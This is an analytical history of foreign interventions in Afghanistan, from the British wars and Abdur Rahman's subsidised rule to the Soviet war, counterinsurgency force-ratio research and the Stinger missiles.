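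Britain could still defeat the main Afghan army and take the capital eight months after losing its garrison. Ellenborough had decided against keeping the country before Pollock reached Kabul, so the second withdrawal was a choice. The victory does not prove that Britain could have held Afghanistan. Pollock and Nott stayed for about a month, with fresh armies and no government to run. The army of 1839 had also found its first month easy.

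### Why the occupation failed

Bad command explains the size of the disaster better than it explains the revolt. Nott at Kandahar and Sale at Jalalabad held out against similar enemies, and a strong attack on 2 November might well have ended the rising in Kabul while most of the chiefs were still waiting to see who would win. But Elphinstone did not cause the grievances in Kohistan or the passes. A better general would probably have saved the garrison but left the government in London still dissatisfied with the cost of supporting the king.

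The cut to the Ghilzai chiefs' subsidy may well have set the timing of the Kabul uprising. It led them to close the road, which drew Sale's brigade away from the city a few weeks before the uprising began. It was also an absurd way to save money. Yet the attacks continued after Macgregor restored the subsidy, which suggests that the chiefs either wanted more than that or no longer believed the British would keep paying it. The British had already failed to pay Mir Masjidi and his brother as promised.

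Religion helped people with different complaints to act together. Letters calling on Muslims to rise against the unbelievers had circulated for months, some of them apparently under Shuja's own seal, and when Macnaghten met the rebel leaders in December, the heads of nearly all the main tribes were there. "National revolt" describes the uprising less well, because the leaders agreed that foreign troops should go but not on who should rule, and they spent much of 1842 fighting each other. Aminullah Khan went back to serving Shuja once the British had left.

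Shuja held the Bala Hissar for three months after his British protectors marched away. He played the factions against each other, and Dalrymple thinks he looked as though he might keep his throne. Then his godson assassinated him in April, in a quarrel over which of two allies Shuja favoured. Three months is too short to show that he could have ruled alone, but surviving that long suggests that he was not simply a hopeless ruler and that British protection was one of his weaknesses.

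Yapp's emphasis on the chiefs seems the most persuasive, because it connects these causes. In two years the British had taken troops, revenue and offices from the people any Afghan king had to govern through, and the subsidy cuts took more from many of them at once. After 1843 Dost Mohammad ruled without such interference from British officers. He reigned for another twenty years and extended his rule to roughly the country's present borders. In 1857, by then receiving a British subsidy, he stayed neutral while much of the Company's Indian army mutinied.

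## How Britain controlled Afghan foreign policy after 1880 without occupying the country

Dost Mohammad's neutrality in 1857 suggested that Britain could get what it most needed from Kabul by paying a subsidy. Lord Northbrook, viceroy of India until 1876, thought the Russian threat to India was imaginary and would not ask the amir to accept British officers. His successor, Lord Lytton, wanted more from Kabul. He was instructed to follow the "Forward Policy" of bringing Afghanistan under British protection before Russia, which was conquering Central Asia, could reach it.

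According to Kakar (2006), in *A political and diplomatic history of Afghanistan, 1863-1901*, Lytton asked Sher Ali, Dost Mohammad's son and successor, to let Britain direct his foreign relations and station officers on his frontiers. In return, Britain would ally itself with him and recognise his chosen heir. Sher Ali refused.

### The invasion of 1878 and the Treaty of Gandamak

In July 1878 a Russian mission arrived in Kabul without an invitation. Lytton insisted that the amir, Sher Ali, receive a British mission as well, but Afghan troops turned the British mission back at the Khyber Pass in September. Lytton then gave Sher Ali until 20 November to apologise, and three British columns entered Afghanistan on 21 November. Sher Ali's answer, dated 19 November, arrived on the 30th and contained no apology, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Gandomak, Treaty of*.

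The invasion was again easy. Sher Ali went north to ask for Russian help, did not get it, and died in February 1879. He had recently released his son Yakub Khan after four years in prison. In May, Yakub Khan signed a treaty at Gandamak, close to where the Kabul garrison had made its last stand in 1842.

Yakub agreed to conduct his foreign relations on British advice. He also gave up the administration of three border districts and control of the Khyber and Michni passes. Britain promised him 600,000 rupees a year and protection against foreign attack. Article 4 of the treaty (*1879, 26 mai, Traité de Gandamak*, Documents de droit international) placed a British representative in Kabul with "a suitable escort". In Article 5, Britain promised that its agents would never interfere in Afghanistan's internal administration.

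Putting a British envoy in Kabul repeated part of the error of 1839. Sir Louis Cavagnari, who had negotiated the treaty, was much less able to take over the government than William Macnaghten had been, because he had about 75 soldiers rather than an army. But his presence still made the amir look like a British dependant, which worried Yakub enough that he showed the treaty to only a few courtiers. Article 5 may not have meant much, because Lytton hoped power would gradually pass from the amir to the envoy, and Kakar writes that Cavagnari behaved in Kabul as though he were already its ruler.

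On 3 September 1879, six weeks after Cavagnari took up his post, mutinous Afghan regiments angry over unpaid wages stormed his compound and killed him and nearly all his staff and escort. Yakub either could not or would not stop them.

### The second occupation

General Frederick Roberts reoccupied Kabul in October. According to the Government of India's own account, in Qatar Digital Library's *A collection of treaties, engagements and sanads relating to India* (1933), Yakub abdicated "voluntarily". Yakub later claimed the British had forced him out. His version is easier to believe, because Roberts's chief of staff, Charles MacGregor, noted in his diary that the amir was a prisoner.

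Roberts set up a commission to try people for the attack on the embassy. An official report recorded 89 hangings, while an Indian member of the commission reportedly put the total at 170, including 70 men hanged for fighting the British. MacGregor wrote that men were "being simply murdered under name of justice". In December tens of thousands of Afghans besieged Roberts in the Sherpur cantonment outside Kabul. He had about 7,000 men and good walls, and his food was stored inside them, unlike General Elphinstone's in 1841. The besiegers attacked on 23 December, failed and dispersed.

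Roberts had shown that a competent general could survive a rising in Kabul, but Britain still had nobody to govern the country. Lytton planned to break it up, so he recognised a separate ruler in Kandahar and looked for someone to take Kabul and the north. The best candidate was Abdur Rahman, a grandson of Dost Mohammad. He had spent eleven years in Samarkand on a Russian pension and crossed into northern Afghanistan with followers early in 1880.

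The British had already opened talks with Abdur Rahman when William Gladstone's Liberals won the election of April 1880. Gladstone had campaigned against the war. Lytton resigned as viceroy of India, and his successor, Lord Ripon, continued the talks but wanted to withdraw the army. Britain recognised Abdur Rahman as amir of Kabul on 22 July.

Five days later Ayub Khan, Yakub's brother and the ruler of Herat, defeated a British force of about 2,500 at Maiwand, west of Kandahar. Nearly a thousand of its soldiers died, and Ayub besieged Kandahar. Roberts marched from Kabul with about 10,000 men, covered more than 300 miles in about three weeks, and routed Ayub on 1 September. By most accounts Abdur Rahman used his influence to keep the tribes along the route from attacking. He had good reason to help, because Ayub was his chief rival for the throne.

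Maiwand made the separate state of Kandahar look hopeless. Its ruler could not survive without British troops and retired to India on a pension. Conservatives wanted to keep the city, and the House of Lords voted against giving it up, but Gladstone's government handed it to Abdur Rahman in April 1881. Abdur Rahman had not wanted it at first, because he lacked the arms and transport to defend it.

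### The bargain with Abdur Rahman

Britain and the new amir, Abdur Rahman, did not sign a treaty in 1880. British officials explained their terms at a conference north of Kabul on 31 July and 1 August, and their political officer, Lepel Griffin, gave the amir a letter. The table compares these terms with those of 1879.

| | Gandamak, 1879 | Terms with Abdur Rahman, 1880 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign relations | On British advice | On British advice |
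| Protection | Money, arms or troops against foreign attack | Help against unprovoked attack, if he followed British advice |
| Representative in Kabul | A British officer with an escort | An Indian Muslim agent |
| Money | 600,000 rupees a year | Money and arms as the Government of India thought necessary; a fixed subsidy from 1883 |
| Border districts | Britain administered Kurram, Pishin and Sibi and owed the amir any surplus revenue | The three districts ceased to be part of Afghanistan |
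| Khyber and Michni passes | British control | British control |
| Kandahar | Returned to the amir | A separate state, until Britain gave it to him in 1881 |

Britain therefore kept most of what it had gained in the Treaty of Gandamak, including the land, but dropped the requirement for a British resident. The last British troops left Kabul on the morning of 11 August 1880, after a farewell meeting with the amir.

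In 1883 Ripon fixed the subsidy at 1.2 million rupees a year, or £120,000 at the conventional rate. That was less than a tenth of what Shah Shuja had cost the Indian treasury. According to Hansard, Lord Kimberley, the Secretary of State for India, told the House of Lords that the money was "personal to the Ameer" and meant for his troops and defences. He added that there was still no treaty and that the amir had made no promises about trade.

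Ten years later, as part of the frontier settlement, the sum rose to 1.8 million rupees. The rupee had lost so much value that the larger sum was still worth about £120,000 at the rate fixed at the end of the decade. From March 1897 the amir received another 50,000 rupees a year to administer Wakhan, a mountainous strip in the north-east that separated the Russian and British empires.

### Why this client kept his throne

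Abdur Rahman arrived with his own men, unlike Shah Shuja, who had returned with a British army. The leading chiefs of the north welcomed him, and he had supporters in Kohistan, the district that had turned against the British in 1840. He tried to rally the country to his own cause before accepting the British offer. But Kakar writes that Abdur Rahman's British connection and his struggle with Ayub alienated the Durrani Pashtuns and most of the men who had fought the occupation.

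The more important difference is that Abdur Rahman fought his own wars. Ayub took Kandahar from the amir's governor in the summer of 1881. Abdur Rahman defeated him there in September, and the amir's forces went on to take Herat. In 1888 Abdur Rahman's cousin Ishaq Khan, the governor of the north, proclaimed himself amir and marched on Kabul with the northern army. Abdur Rahman's troops beat him near Haibak, according to the official account at Qatar Digital Library. British money and rifles helped in these wars, but no British soldiers took part. The British also let Abdur Rahman deal with his enemies by Afghan methods, which they had not let Shuja do.

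He also kept the British visibly at a distance. He refused a telegraph line from Peshawar to Kabul and a railway from Kandahar to Herat, and stopped the work of a British mining specialist. He publicly described the subsidy as payment for shielding India from Russia, but privately called it a poll tax, the levy that a Muslim ruler takes from non-Muslims. Kakar fairly regards this isolation as a choice of "medieval autocracy" over modernisation, but it also avoided the visible ties to Britain that had ruined Shuja and Yakub.

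The two sides cooperated because both feared Russia. The amir could not resist a Russian invasion alone, and British officials preferred a strong ruler in Kabul to defending the Hindu Kush themselves. Britain had another hold over him. Yakub was living in India on a British pension, and Ayub joined him there in 1888 with more than 800 followers. Abdur Rahman suspected that the British kept Ayub to put pressure on him.

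### What his rule cost Afghans

Kakar counts more than 40 rebellions against Abdur Rahman, including a major Ghilzai uprising in 1886–87. After Ishaq's defeat, the amir punished the people of the north so harshly that the viceroy, Lord Lansdowne, wrote to him calling his conduct "abhorrent to civilization". Abdur Rahman took this as interference and never forgave Lansdowne.

The Hazaras suffered most. Most of their central highlands had been self-governing until the amir's army moved in and began to tax and disarm the people there. They rebelled in 1892. Abdur Rahman had Sunni clerics declare a holy war against the Shia Hazaras, and he recruited tribal fighters by promising them land and captives. His forces had crushed the revolt by the end of 1893. Merchants sold thousands of Hazaras as slaves, Pashtun nomads received much of their pasture, and many survivors fled to Quetta or to Mashhad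 in Persia. Writers often claim that more than half of all Hazaras died or fled, which may be right, but nobody had counted the population beforehand.

Britain was paying for the army that did this, and it increased the subsidy in November 1893, just after the Hazara war. Some of this violence would probably have happened under any amir trying to centralise the country, but British arms made Abdur Rahman's campaigns more effective. Britain could do little more than object by letter, because it had promised to stay out of Afghan internal affairs.

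### Panjdeh and the Durand agreement

The first serious test came from Russia, which took the oasis of Merv in 1884. The amir sent a garrison to Panjdeh, an oasis further south whose Turkmen inhabitants had long paid taxes to Herat, according to a paper in *St Petersburg International Conference of Afghan Studies*. Russia considered Panjdeh outside Afghanistan. An Anglo-Russian understanding of 1873 did not settle the matter. In the definition Britain had proposed, the desert beyond the north-western Afghan districts belonged to "independent tribes of Turcomans", which helped Russia's case.

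On 30 March 1885 Russian troops attacked the Afghan garrison at Panjdeh and killed several hundred Afghans. Gladstone asked Parliament for £11 million, partly to prepare for war with Russia. Abdur Rahman was then visiting the viceroy in India and took the news calmly. He had little desire for two European armies to fight over an oasis in his country. In September Britain and Russia agreed that Russia would keep Panjdeh and Afghanistan would keep the Zulfikar Pass to the west.

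The British guarantee therefore failed to protect a place the amir regarded as his. It may still have protected Herat, since Russia advanced no further. The amir did not respond by looking for a better patron. In 1893 he even followed British advice to give up lands north of the upper Oxus in exchange for territory south of the river, a clear sign of his obedience in foreign policy.

The amir was much less willing to settle his border with India. From 1888 he put off British requests to send a mission to Kabul. When Lansdowne proposed sending Roberts with a large escort, the amir said he would need 100,000 men to receive 10,000 such guests. He gave way only when Russia advanced in the Pamirs. Mortimer Durand then came with a small civilian party, and he and the amir signed the border agreement on 12 November 1893.

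Abdur Rahman kept Asmar and gained the Birmal valley. He gave up his claim to Chagai and promised not to interfere in Swat, Bajaur or Chitral. He also received the larger subsidy and permission to import arms freely. The official account at Qatar Digital Library praises the "friendly spirit" of the talks, but Kakar treats the agreement as the loss of a vast region, and the pressure on Abdur Rahman beforehand supports that view. Insurgents would later take refuge across the line, which also caused Britain trouble on its own side. Many of the frontier tribes revolted in 1897, and the Indian army needed tens of thousands of troops to subdue them.

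### The end of British control

Abdur Rahman died in October 1901, and his son Habibullah succeeded him without a fight. British officials held that the bargain had been with his father personally, and they tried to get better terms. Habibullah refused, and in 1905 Britain signed a treaty that simply renewed the old terms. During the First World War, a German and Ottoman mission urged him to attack India. He stayed neutral while Britain had few troops to spare, and he expected a large reward for it.

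An assassin killed the emir, Habibullah, in February 1919. His son Amanullah took the throne and wrote to the viceroy on behalf of "our independent and free government". With many Afghans doubting that he had punished the right people for the murder, Amanullah declared a holy war against Britain. Afghan troops crossed the frontier in early May. British forces drove most of them back and bombed Jalalabad and Kabul from the air, but the Khyber Rifles defected and many of the militiamen in Waziristan deserted. Amanullah asked for an armistice before the end of the month.

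Britain did better in the fighting but still gave up control of Afghan foreign policy. The peace of August 1919 cancelled the subsidy and the right to import arms through India. An attached letter, which Britain did not publish at the time, declared Afghanistan "officially free and independent in its internal and external affairs" (quoted in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Afghan Treaty of 1921*). British negotiators then spent two years trying to recover some special influence and failed. During the talks, Amanullah ratified a treaty with Soviet Russia.

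### Whether it was a success

Hainy-Khaleeli considers the second war a marked improvement on the first, since Britain installed its candidate, took territory and had a client state until 1919. Britain largely achieved its main aim. For 39 years no Russian army came near Kabul and no amir allied with Russia. Lord Curzon, a later viceroy, judged that Abdur Rahman had always stayed within British policy on the larger questions. Britain kept this control through a very limited form of indirect rule, requiring obedience on foreign relations and almost nothing else.

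But Britain never held Afghanistan. It could not get a telegraph line built there, let alone protect the Hazaras. The arrangement also depended on the amir finding it useful. Abdur Rahman found it useful largely because he feared Russia. By 1919 revolution had broken up the Russian empire, and the new amir, Amanullah, had more to gain at home from defying Britain than from taking its money.

The low price also excludes the war that came first. Britain and India spent around £20 million on it, and perhaps 10,000 of their soldiers died, most of them from disease. Britain may have been able to get some of the same results without fighting. In 1873 Sher Ali had asked for a firm promise of help against Russia, which Britain would not give. He might never have let Britain direct his foreign relations, but one of his main objections in 1877 was to the demand for British officers, which Britain dropped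 three years later for Abdur Rahman.

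## Troop numbers, terrain and the Soviet war

Before its invasion, the Soviet Union had much more influence in Kabul than Britain had under Abdur Rahman. It had armed and trained the Afghan army since the 1950s, and after the communist coup of April 1978 its advisers worked in most ministries and military headquarters. The new government decreed land redistribution and limits on bride price, and arrested or killed many of the clerics and landowners who might have opposed it. By autumn 1979, revolts had spread to most provinces.

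### A limited intervention

Soviet leaders approved the invasion on 12 December 1979 as a short operation to rescue an ally. Their troops would remove Amin, garrison the main cities, airfields and roads, and free the Afghan army to fight the rebels. According to the Soviet general Aleksandr Lyakhovsky's history of the war, the chief of the general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, objected that the planned force of about 75,000 could not stabilise the country. The defence minister overruled him. In 1968 Moscow had sent more than 200,000 troops to occupy Czechoslovakia, which had about as many people as Afghanistan and no armed rebellion.

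The Soviet plan depended on the Afghan army, which shrank from perhaps 80,000 men to roughly 30,000 by the end of 1980 as soldiers went home or joined the mujahideen, often taking their rifles. In February 1980 Kabul's shopkeepers went on strike, crowds filled the streets, and troops killed several hundred people. Within weeks Soviet units were running their own offensives in the eastern valleys.

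The Soviet force, the 40th Army, grew to about 110,000 soldiers, but only a minority could go out and look for the enemy, and those who did usually had to return to base afterward. Nearly all the army's fuel and ammunition came by road from the Soviet border, much of it through the Salang tunnel. By the later years, more than 800 small posts, manned by about a fifth of the army, guarded the roads, pipelines and approaches to the cities. Many other soldiers drove trucks, repaired vehicles or protected bases.

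### The Panjshir offensives

The Panjshir valley runs north-east for about 100 kilometres from near the southern approach to the Salang Pass. Massoud's men used it as a base for raiding convoys, so the 40th Army could not ignore them. By the usual count, Soviet and Afghan government forces attacked the valley nine times between 1980 and 1985.

The May 1982 offensive in the Panjshir used about 12,000 troops. Helicopters landed battalions along the valley behind Massoud's positions while an armoured column drove up the road from the valley's mouth. The attackers took the valley floor, and Massoud's fighters moved into the side valleys. Garrisons stayed in the lower Panjshir but controlled little beyond the range of their guns. The Soviet command attacked again in late summer with much the same result, then agreed a truce with Massoud in January 1983. During the truce, which lasted more than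 a year, Soviet convoys faced fewer attacks, and Massoud trained new units and extended his organisation to the north.

In April 1984 the Soviet command tried a heavier attack, with bombers flying from bases in the Soviet Union. Massoud had informants in the Afghan government's forces and had already moved most of the civilians out. On 30 April a Soviet battalion entered a side valley without securing the heights and lost about 60 men in an ambush. In June 1985 mujahideen overran an Afghan army base at Peshghor, inside the valley, and took several hundred prisoners, which prompted another offensive. The last Soviet garrison left the Panjshir in 1988.

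These operations had to be repeated, but they protected the Salang road for a time, and the truce was a real gain for an army that depended on the road. However, the Panjshir had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants before the war, so the attackers of May 1982 had about 120 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, a density few occupations have reached. The 40th Army could sustain this only for a few weeks in one valley, by taking troops from elsewhere.

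The same thing happened on a larger scale near the Pakistani border in the winter of 1987–88. Some 20,000 Soviet and Afghan troops fought their way along the road from Gardez to the besieged town of Khost and brought in supplies. They withdrew in January, and the mujahideen closed the road again.

### Bombing and empty villages

The Soviet army could still bomb areas it could not hold. Aircraft and artillery struck villages that sheltered mujahideen or lay near an ambush, and ground troops destroyed crops and irrigation works. When Swedish relief workers surveyed farmers who were still in Afghanistan in 1985, more than half reported that their villages or fields had been bombed that year, and more than a quarter had lost irrigation systems or livestock.

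About five million Afghans had left the country by the late 1980s, over three million of them for Pakistan and most of the rest for Iran. Perhaps two million more moved within Afghanistan, many to Kabul, which the government held and the air force did not bomb. The number of dead is much less certain. Khalidi's estimate of 877,000 is 6 to 7 per cent of the pre-war population, and Sliwinski's of 1.25 million is about 9 per cent. In Sliwinski's interviews with refugees, bombing was the largest single cause of death. Refugees came disproportionately from the worst-hit districts, which would raise his total, but families with no survivors could not be interviewed, which would lower it. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

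Emptying the villages hurt the mujahideen, who had relied on villagers for bread, shelter and warning of Soviet movements. In deserted districts they had to carry food as well as ammunition, and some commanders abandoned areas where they could no longer feed their men. But it was a flawed way to win the war, because most of the people it displaced went to camps abroad, outside government control. There, aid agencies fed their families and the resistance parties recruited their sons. Men whose wives and children were safe in Pakistan, and who had no harvest to bring in, were also freer to spend the summer fighting.

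### How many soldiers would have been enough

The best-known answer is 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. People usually attribute it to James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND research institute, but his paper *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) set no such minimum. Quinlivan began from an observation by Richard Clutterbuck, a British officer who had served in Malaya, that the number of guerrillas is a poor guide to the number of troops needed to beat them. Most of a government's forces protect people and cut them off from the guerrillas, which takes more troops when the population is larger, however few guerrillas there are.

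Quinlivan then collected examples. The United States had 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in peacetime, and the American constabulary in occupied Germany had about the same. India was using 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, in a campaign that human rights groups condemned for disappearances and summary executions. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952 and in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. He called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and thought that having enough troops was necessary for success but did not guarantee it. The US Army and Marine Corps manual of 2006 went further and gave 20 per 1,000 as a figure often considered the minimum, though it cautioned that everything depended on the situation.

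The table applies the calculation to Afghanistan. The figure for Afghan forces in the 1980s is a rough total for the army, police and security service, and published estimates differ widely.

| | Soviet peak, mid-1980s | US-led peak, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops | 110,000 | 130,000 |
| Afghan government forces, on paper | About 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Population used | 13.5 million (pre-war) | 30 million |
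| Foreign troops per 1,000 people | 8 | 4 |
| Foreign and Afghan forces per 1,000 | 16 | 14 |
| Total needed for 20 per 1,000 | 270,000 | 600,000 |

Both occupiers fell short, though by less than foreign troop numbers alone suggest. The ratios also depend heavily on the population and troop figures used. If the Afghan population in 2011 was 26 million, which is closer to the Afghan government's estimate, the US-led total rises from 14 to between 16 and 17 troops per 1,000 people. Excluding soldiers who were on the official rosters but missing would lower it again.

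By the mid-1980s, the Soviet army and its Afghan allies had almost exactly the supposed minimum ratio of troops to population. Perhaps 11 million people remained in the country, which would give the Soviet army alone 10 troops per 1,000 people, and about 19 with its Afghan allies. Much of this improvement came from people fleeing. Each family that left for a refugee camp raised the ratio, even if some of its members came back to fight.

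The timing of the American effort also matters. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) put the foreign presence in October 2003 at about 0.5 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, when the Taliban were still weak and regrouping. Foreign troop numbers peaked almost eight years later, by which time the Taliban had rebuilt their organisation in much of the south and east.

The Soviet armed forces had more than four million men, so the limit on the 40th Army's size was largely a political choice, although a larger force would have needed more supplies over the same few roads. The Americans faced a tighter limit because volunteers have to go home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that keeping just over 10 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in a country of one million could occupy about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. With a third of the force deployed at a time on six-month tours, each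 unit would have a year at home between tours. He concluded that many countries are too populous for outsiders to stabilise. Afghanistan, with 30 million people in 2011, was probably one of them unless Afghans supplied most of the troops.

### Whether there is a threshold at all

The evidence for 20 per 1,000 is thin. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that Quinlivan's conclusions rested on just 13 cases and that similar studies also had small samples. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) examined 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found little support for 20 per 1,000 or any other fixed threshold, and force size was at best a loose guide to who won.

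Governments send more troops to wars that are going badly, so large deployments and bad outcomes will often appear together even if the troops helped. This makes it hard to measure the effect of troop numbers from past wars, but it doesn't support the specific figure of 20 per 1,000. Malaya and Northern Ireland also differed from Afghanistan in ways that probably mattered more than a few soldiers per 1,000. Britain was the established government in both, and the insurgents in Malaya had very little help from abroad.

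A national troop ratio may also predict so little because it doesn't measure how long soldiers stay in one place. In the Panjshir, 12,000 soldiers who spent three weeks in the valley would count the same as 12,000 who lived there for ten years. The difference would matter a great deal to villagers deciding whether to inform on the mujahideen, because the mujahideen would return once the soldiers left.

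### Armies that travel in vehicles

How soldiers live and move may also affect what villagers tell them. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and insurgents who used guerrilla tactics. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and only 40 per cent afterwards. The win rate for weaker states also fell, from 80 to 33 per cent.

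Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. A nineteenth-century army took or bought its food and fodder from the people around it, usually by force or for cash, and so learned who they were. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and has fewer infantrymen to send into villages. It suffers from what Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation", so it struggles to distinguish insurgents from their neighbours and ends up punishing both.

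To test this, they calculated the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's army in the year before the war, and used it to sort 167 wars since 1918 into four levels of mechanisation. Moving from the lowest level to the highest cut the estimated probability of a government victory by 50 per cent, with other factors held constant, though the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7 to 89 per cent. Being a foreign occupier cut the probability by 59 per cent, and substantial outside support for the insurgents, meaning both aid and a sanctuary, cut it by 87 per cent. The confidence interval for that last estimate extends to a fall of 119 per cent, which is impossible for a probability, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

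The Soviet war, which Lyall and Wilson code as a loss, seems to fit their argument, but it cannot show on its own how much the vehicles were to blame. Soviet soldiers moved in armoured columns, lived behind minefields and ate food from home, while Massoud often knew their plans in advance. However, their measure of mechanisation describes the whole Soviet army, including the tank divisions facing NATO, rather than the force in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union also had the other two disadvantages, since it was an occupier and its enemies had foreign suppliers and a border to cross.

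Relying on local supplies was also dangerous. The British garrison in Kabul bought its food locally and had plenty of contact with Afghans, but a revolt still broke out in 1841, partly because of those purchases.

Evidence from Iraq also counts against the theory. Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes an American armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when the city had close to 100 insurgent attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to clear districts, then had its soldiers work on foot from 12 outposts among the population. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie, an American infantry officer, concludes that how commanders use a force matters more than how many vehicles it has. Local tribes were turning against al-Qaeda in the same months, so the brigade's methods don't fully explain the decline. Still, its heavy equipment did not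 stop it from collecting information.

Van Wie and Jacob Walden also found that mechanised units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot between 2004 and 2008. They argue that a crew behind armour has time to check a target, while a soldier in the open has to shoot back at once. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, looked at many conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed. These results weaken one step in Lyall and Wilson's argument, that mechanised armies drive people to the insurgents by killing the wrong ones, though neither directly contradicts their account of who wins. A weaker version of the argument still seems right, which is that vehicles make it easy for an army to avoid the population and a commander has to work against that.

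### Mountains

Most people would first blame the mountains, and *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) is usually cited in support. It covered 161 countries between 1945 and 1999 and found that rough terrain, poverty, political instability and a large population each made a civil war more likely to begin. An otherwise typical country with no mountains had about a 6.5 per cent chance of civil war in a decade, compared with about 13 per cent for one that was half mountainous.

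Later work is divided. Bleaney and Dimico, in *Incidence, Onset and Duration of Civil Wars*, found that mountainous terrain still mattered whichever definition of civil war they used. Tollefsen and Buhaug (2015), in *Insurgency and Inaccessibility*, reported no scientific consensus on the link. One problem is that a country can have mountains in one place and a war in another. Buhaug and Lujala (2005), in *Accounting for Scale*, compared national figures with figures for the conflict zones and found the national ones a poor substitute. *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001* divided Africa into squares 100 kilometres across and found that wars over territory were more likely in areas without much rough terrain. These wars clustered in sparsely populated areas near borders and far from capitals.

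Lyall and Wilson did measure the conflict zone, by averaging five altitude readings from the area of fighting, and found no sign that high ground helped insurgents win. This is limited evidence against Fearon and Laitin, who asked whether a war starts. Mountains may help rebels mostly at the beginning, by letting a small band survive until it becomes a large one. A rebellion that ended early would never have reached the 1,000 deaths needed to enter Lyall and Wilson's data. Altitude is also an imperfect measure of ruggedness, since a high plain can be easy to drive across.

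Mountains can also affect conflict over a longer period. Carter, Shaver and Wright argue in *Places to hide* that rugged country helped distinct ethnic groups form and survive, and so shaped later conflicts between those groups and the state. The Hazaras fit this argument, because their highlands kept them largely self-governing until the 1890s. If the argument is right, some of the effect that statisticians attribute to ethnic politics would ultimately be due to terrain.

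### Helmand

Some of the worst fighting of the American war took place on flat ground. British troops moved into the south-western province of Helmand in 2006, and more foreign soldiers died there than in any other province. The northern districts have hills, but most people live along the Helmand river, in a strip of irrigated farmland with desert on both sides. American engineers built many of its canals from the 1940s onwards.

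The farmland gave the Taliban most of the advantages that the side valleys had given Massoud. Ditches and tree lines hid their movements, thick mud walls stopped bullets, and tall crops blocked the view in summer. Insurgents buried bombs in the few paths and crossings that a patrol could use. The economist Chris Blattman noticed that rebels in northern Uganda could likewise lie unseen in the long grass a few steps from a road. Soviet soldiers had dreaded going into the orchards and vineyards north of Kabul and around Kandahar, which they called *zelyonka*, roughly "the green stuff".

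A stubborn Afghan insurgency therefore needs cover, which can exist at any altitude, but does not need mountains. The case for terrain as a cause of the Soviet failure is narrower but still holds, because the Hindu Kush made convoys depend on the Salang road and gave Massoud a place to wait near it. In Helmand, the open desert made it fairly easy to build and supply enormous bases, but the campaign still failed.

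Helmand eventually had enough troops. At the peak in 2010–11, it had roughly 30,000 foreign soldiers, mostly US Marines and British, for an official population of a little under a million, or more than 30 per 1,000 people before counting Afghan soldiers and police. The Taliban lost most of the central districts, markets reopened, and officials could drive on roads that had been deadly two years before. The British and the Marines left their main base in October 2014. By the end of 2016 the Taliban controlled or contested most of Helmand again, and in March 2017 they took the centre of Sangin, the district where the British had suffered their heaviest losses.

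## Whether Stinger missiles decided the Soviet war

Helicopters partly made up for the 40th Army's shortage of soldiers by guarding convoys and attacking mujahideen who were out of reach of ground units. In September 1986 the mujahideen began firing at the helicopters with Stingers, American shoulder-fired missiles. Less than a year and a half later, Moscow announced a start date for its withdrawal.

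Bearden, the former CIA station chief, has insisted that the Stinger drove the Soviet army out. Informed Comment (2022), the historian Juan Cole's website, rejects this because Gorbachev had decided in 1985 to leave. For Bearden to be right, the missile must have done serious damage early enough to change minds in Moscow.

### The missile and the decision to send it

A Stinger is about 1.5 metres long and weighs 16 kilograms with its launcher. According to StrategyPage (2001), the earliest version had a range of about four kilometres and could hit aircraft at heights of up to 3,500 metres.

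The Stinger finds an aircraft by the heat of its engine and exhaust, using an infrared sensor in the missile's nose that is cooled so it can detect faint sources. When the sensor locks on, the gunner hears a tone and fires. The missile then steers itself, so he can run for cover, and it sends out no radar signal that might warn the aircraft's crew.

Earlier heat-seeking missiles generally needed a view of the hot engine from behind. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* explains that a cooled sensor can follow the exhaust plume instead, which allows shots from almost any direction. A flare hotter than the target can still break the lock. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1987 that the Stinger was better than older missiles at ignoring such decoys.

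The Soviet Union had lost about 320 aircraft in Afghanistan by the end of 1985, by the low estimate in the CIA's *The Costs of Soviet Involvement in Afghanistan* (1987), though this includes accidents. Before 1986 the mujahideen had relied on machine guns and on older Chinese and British missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghans Have U.S. Stinger Missiles, Soviet Confirms* calls them "comparatively ineffective", which is a little unfair given these losses.

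Washington had been arming the mujahideen through Pakistan for years, but officials argued at length before adding the Stinger. The CIA wanted weapons that nobody could trace to the United States, and feared that Moscow would retaliate against Pakistan. Military chiefs at the Pentagon worried about depleting their own stocks and feared that Soviet engineers would copy a captured missile. According to Slate, Soviet agents stole design data from the Greek army anyway. Senator Dennis DeConcini warned that anti-American guerrillas could use the missiles against American aircraft, according to *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s* (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Supporters in Congress and among the Pentagon's civilian officials replied that Soviet helicopters and special forces were wearing down the resistance. President Reagan approved the transfer in the spring of 1986.

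Estimates of the number of Stingers sent range from about 1,000 to about 2,300. StrategyPage's 2001 article gives about 1,000, with some 500 left when the Soviet army withdrew. Safar Publishing's *Stingers and other MANPADS in Soviet Afgan War* also gives about 1,000 and puts the number the mujahideen used at only about 250. StrategyPage (2010) gives 2,000, most of them never fired, and Military Machine, an enthusiasts' site, gives an upper figure of about 2,300. Some of the gap may arise because some sources count missiles shipped to Pakistan and others count only those that reached Afghan gunners.

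### The case that it was decisive

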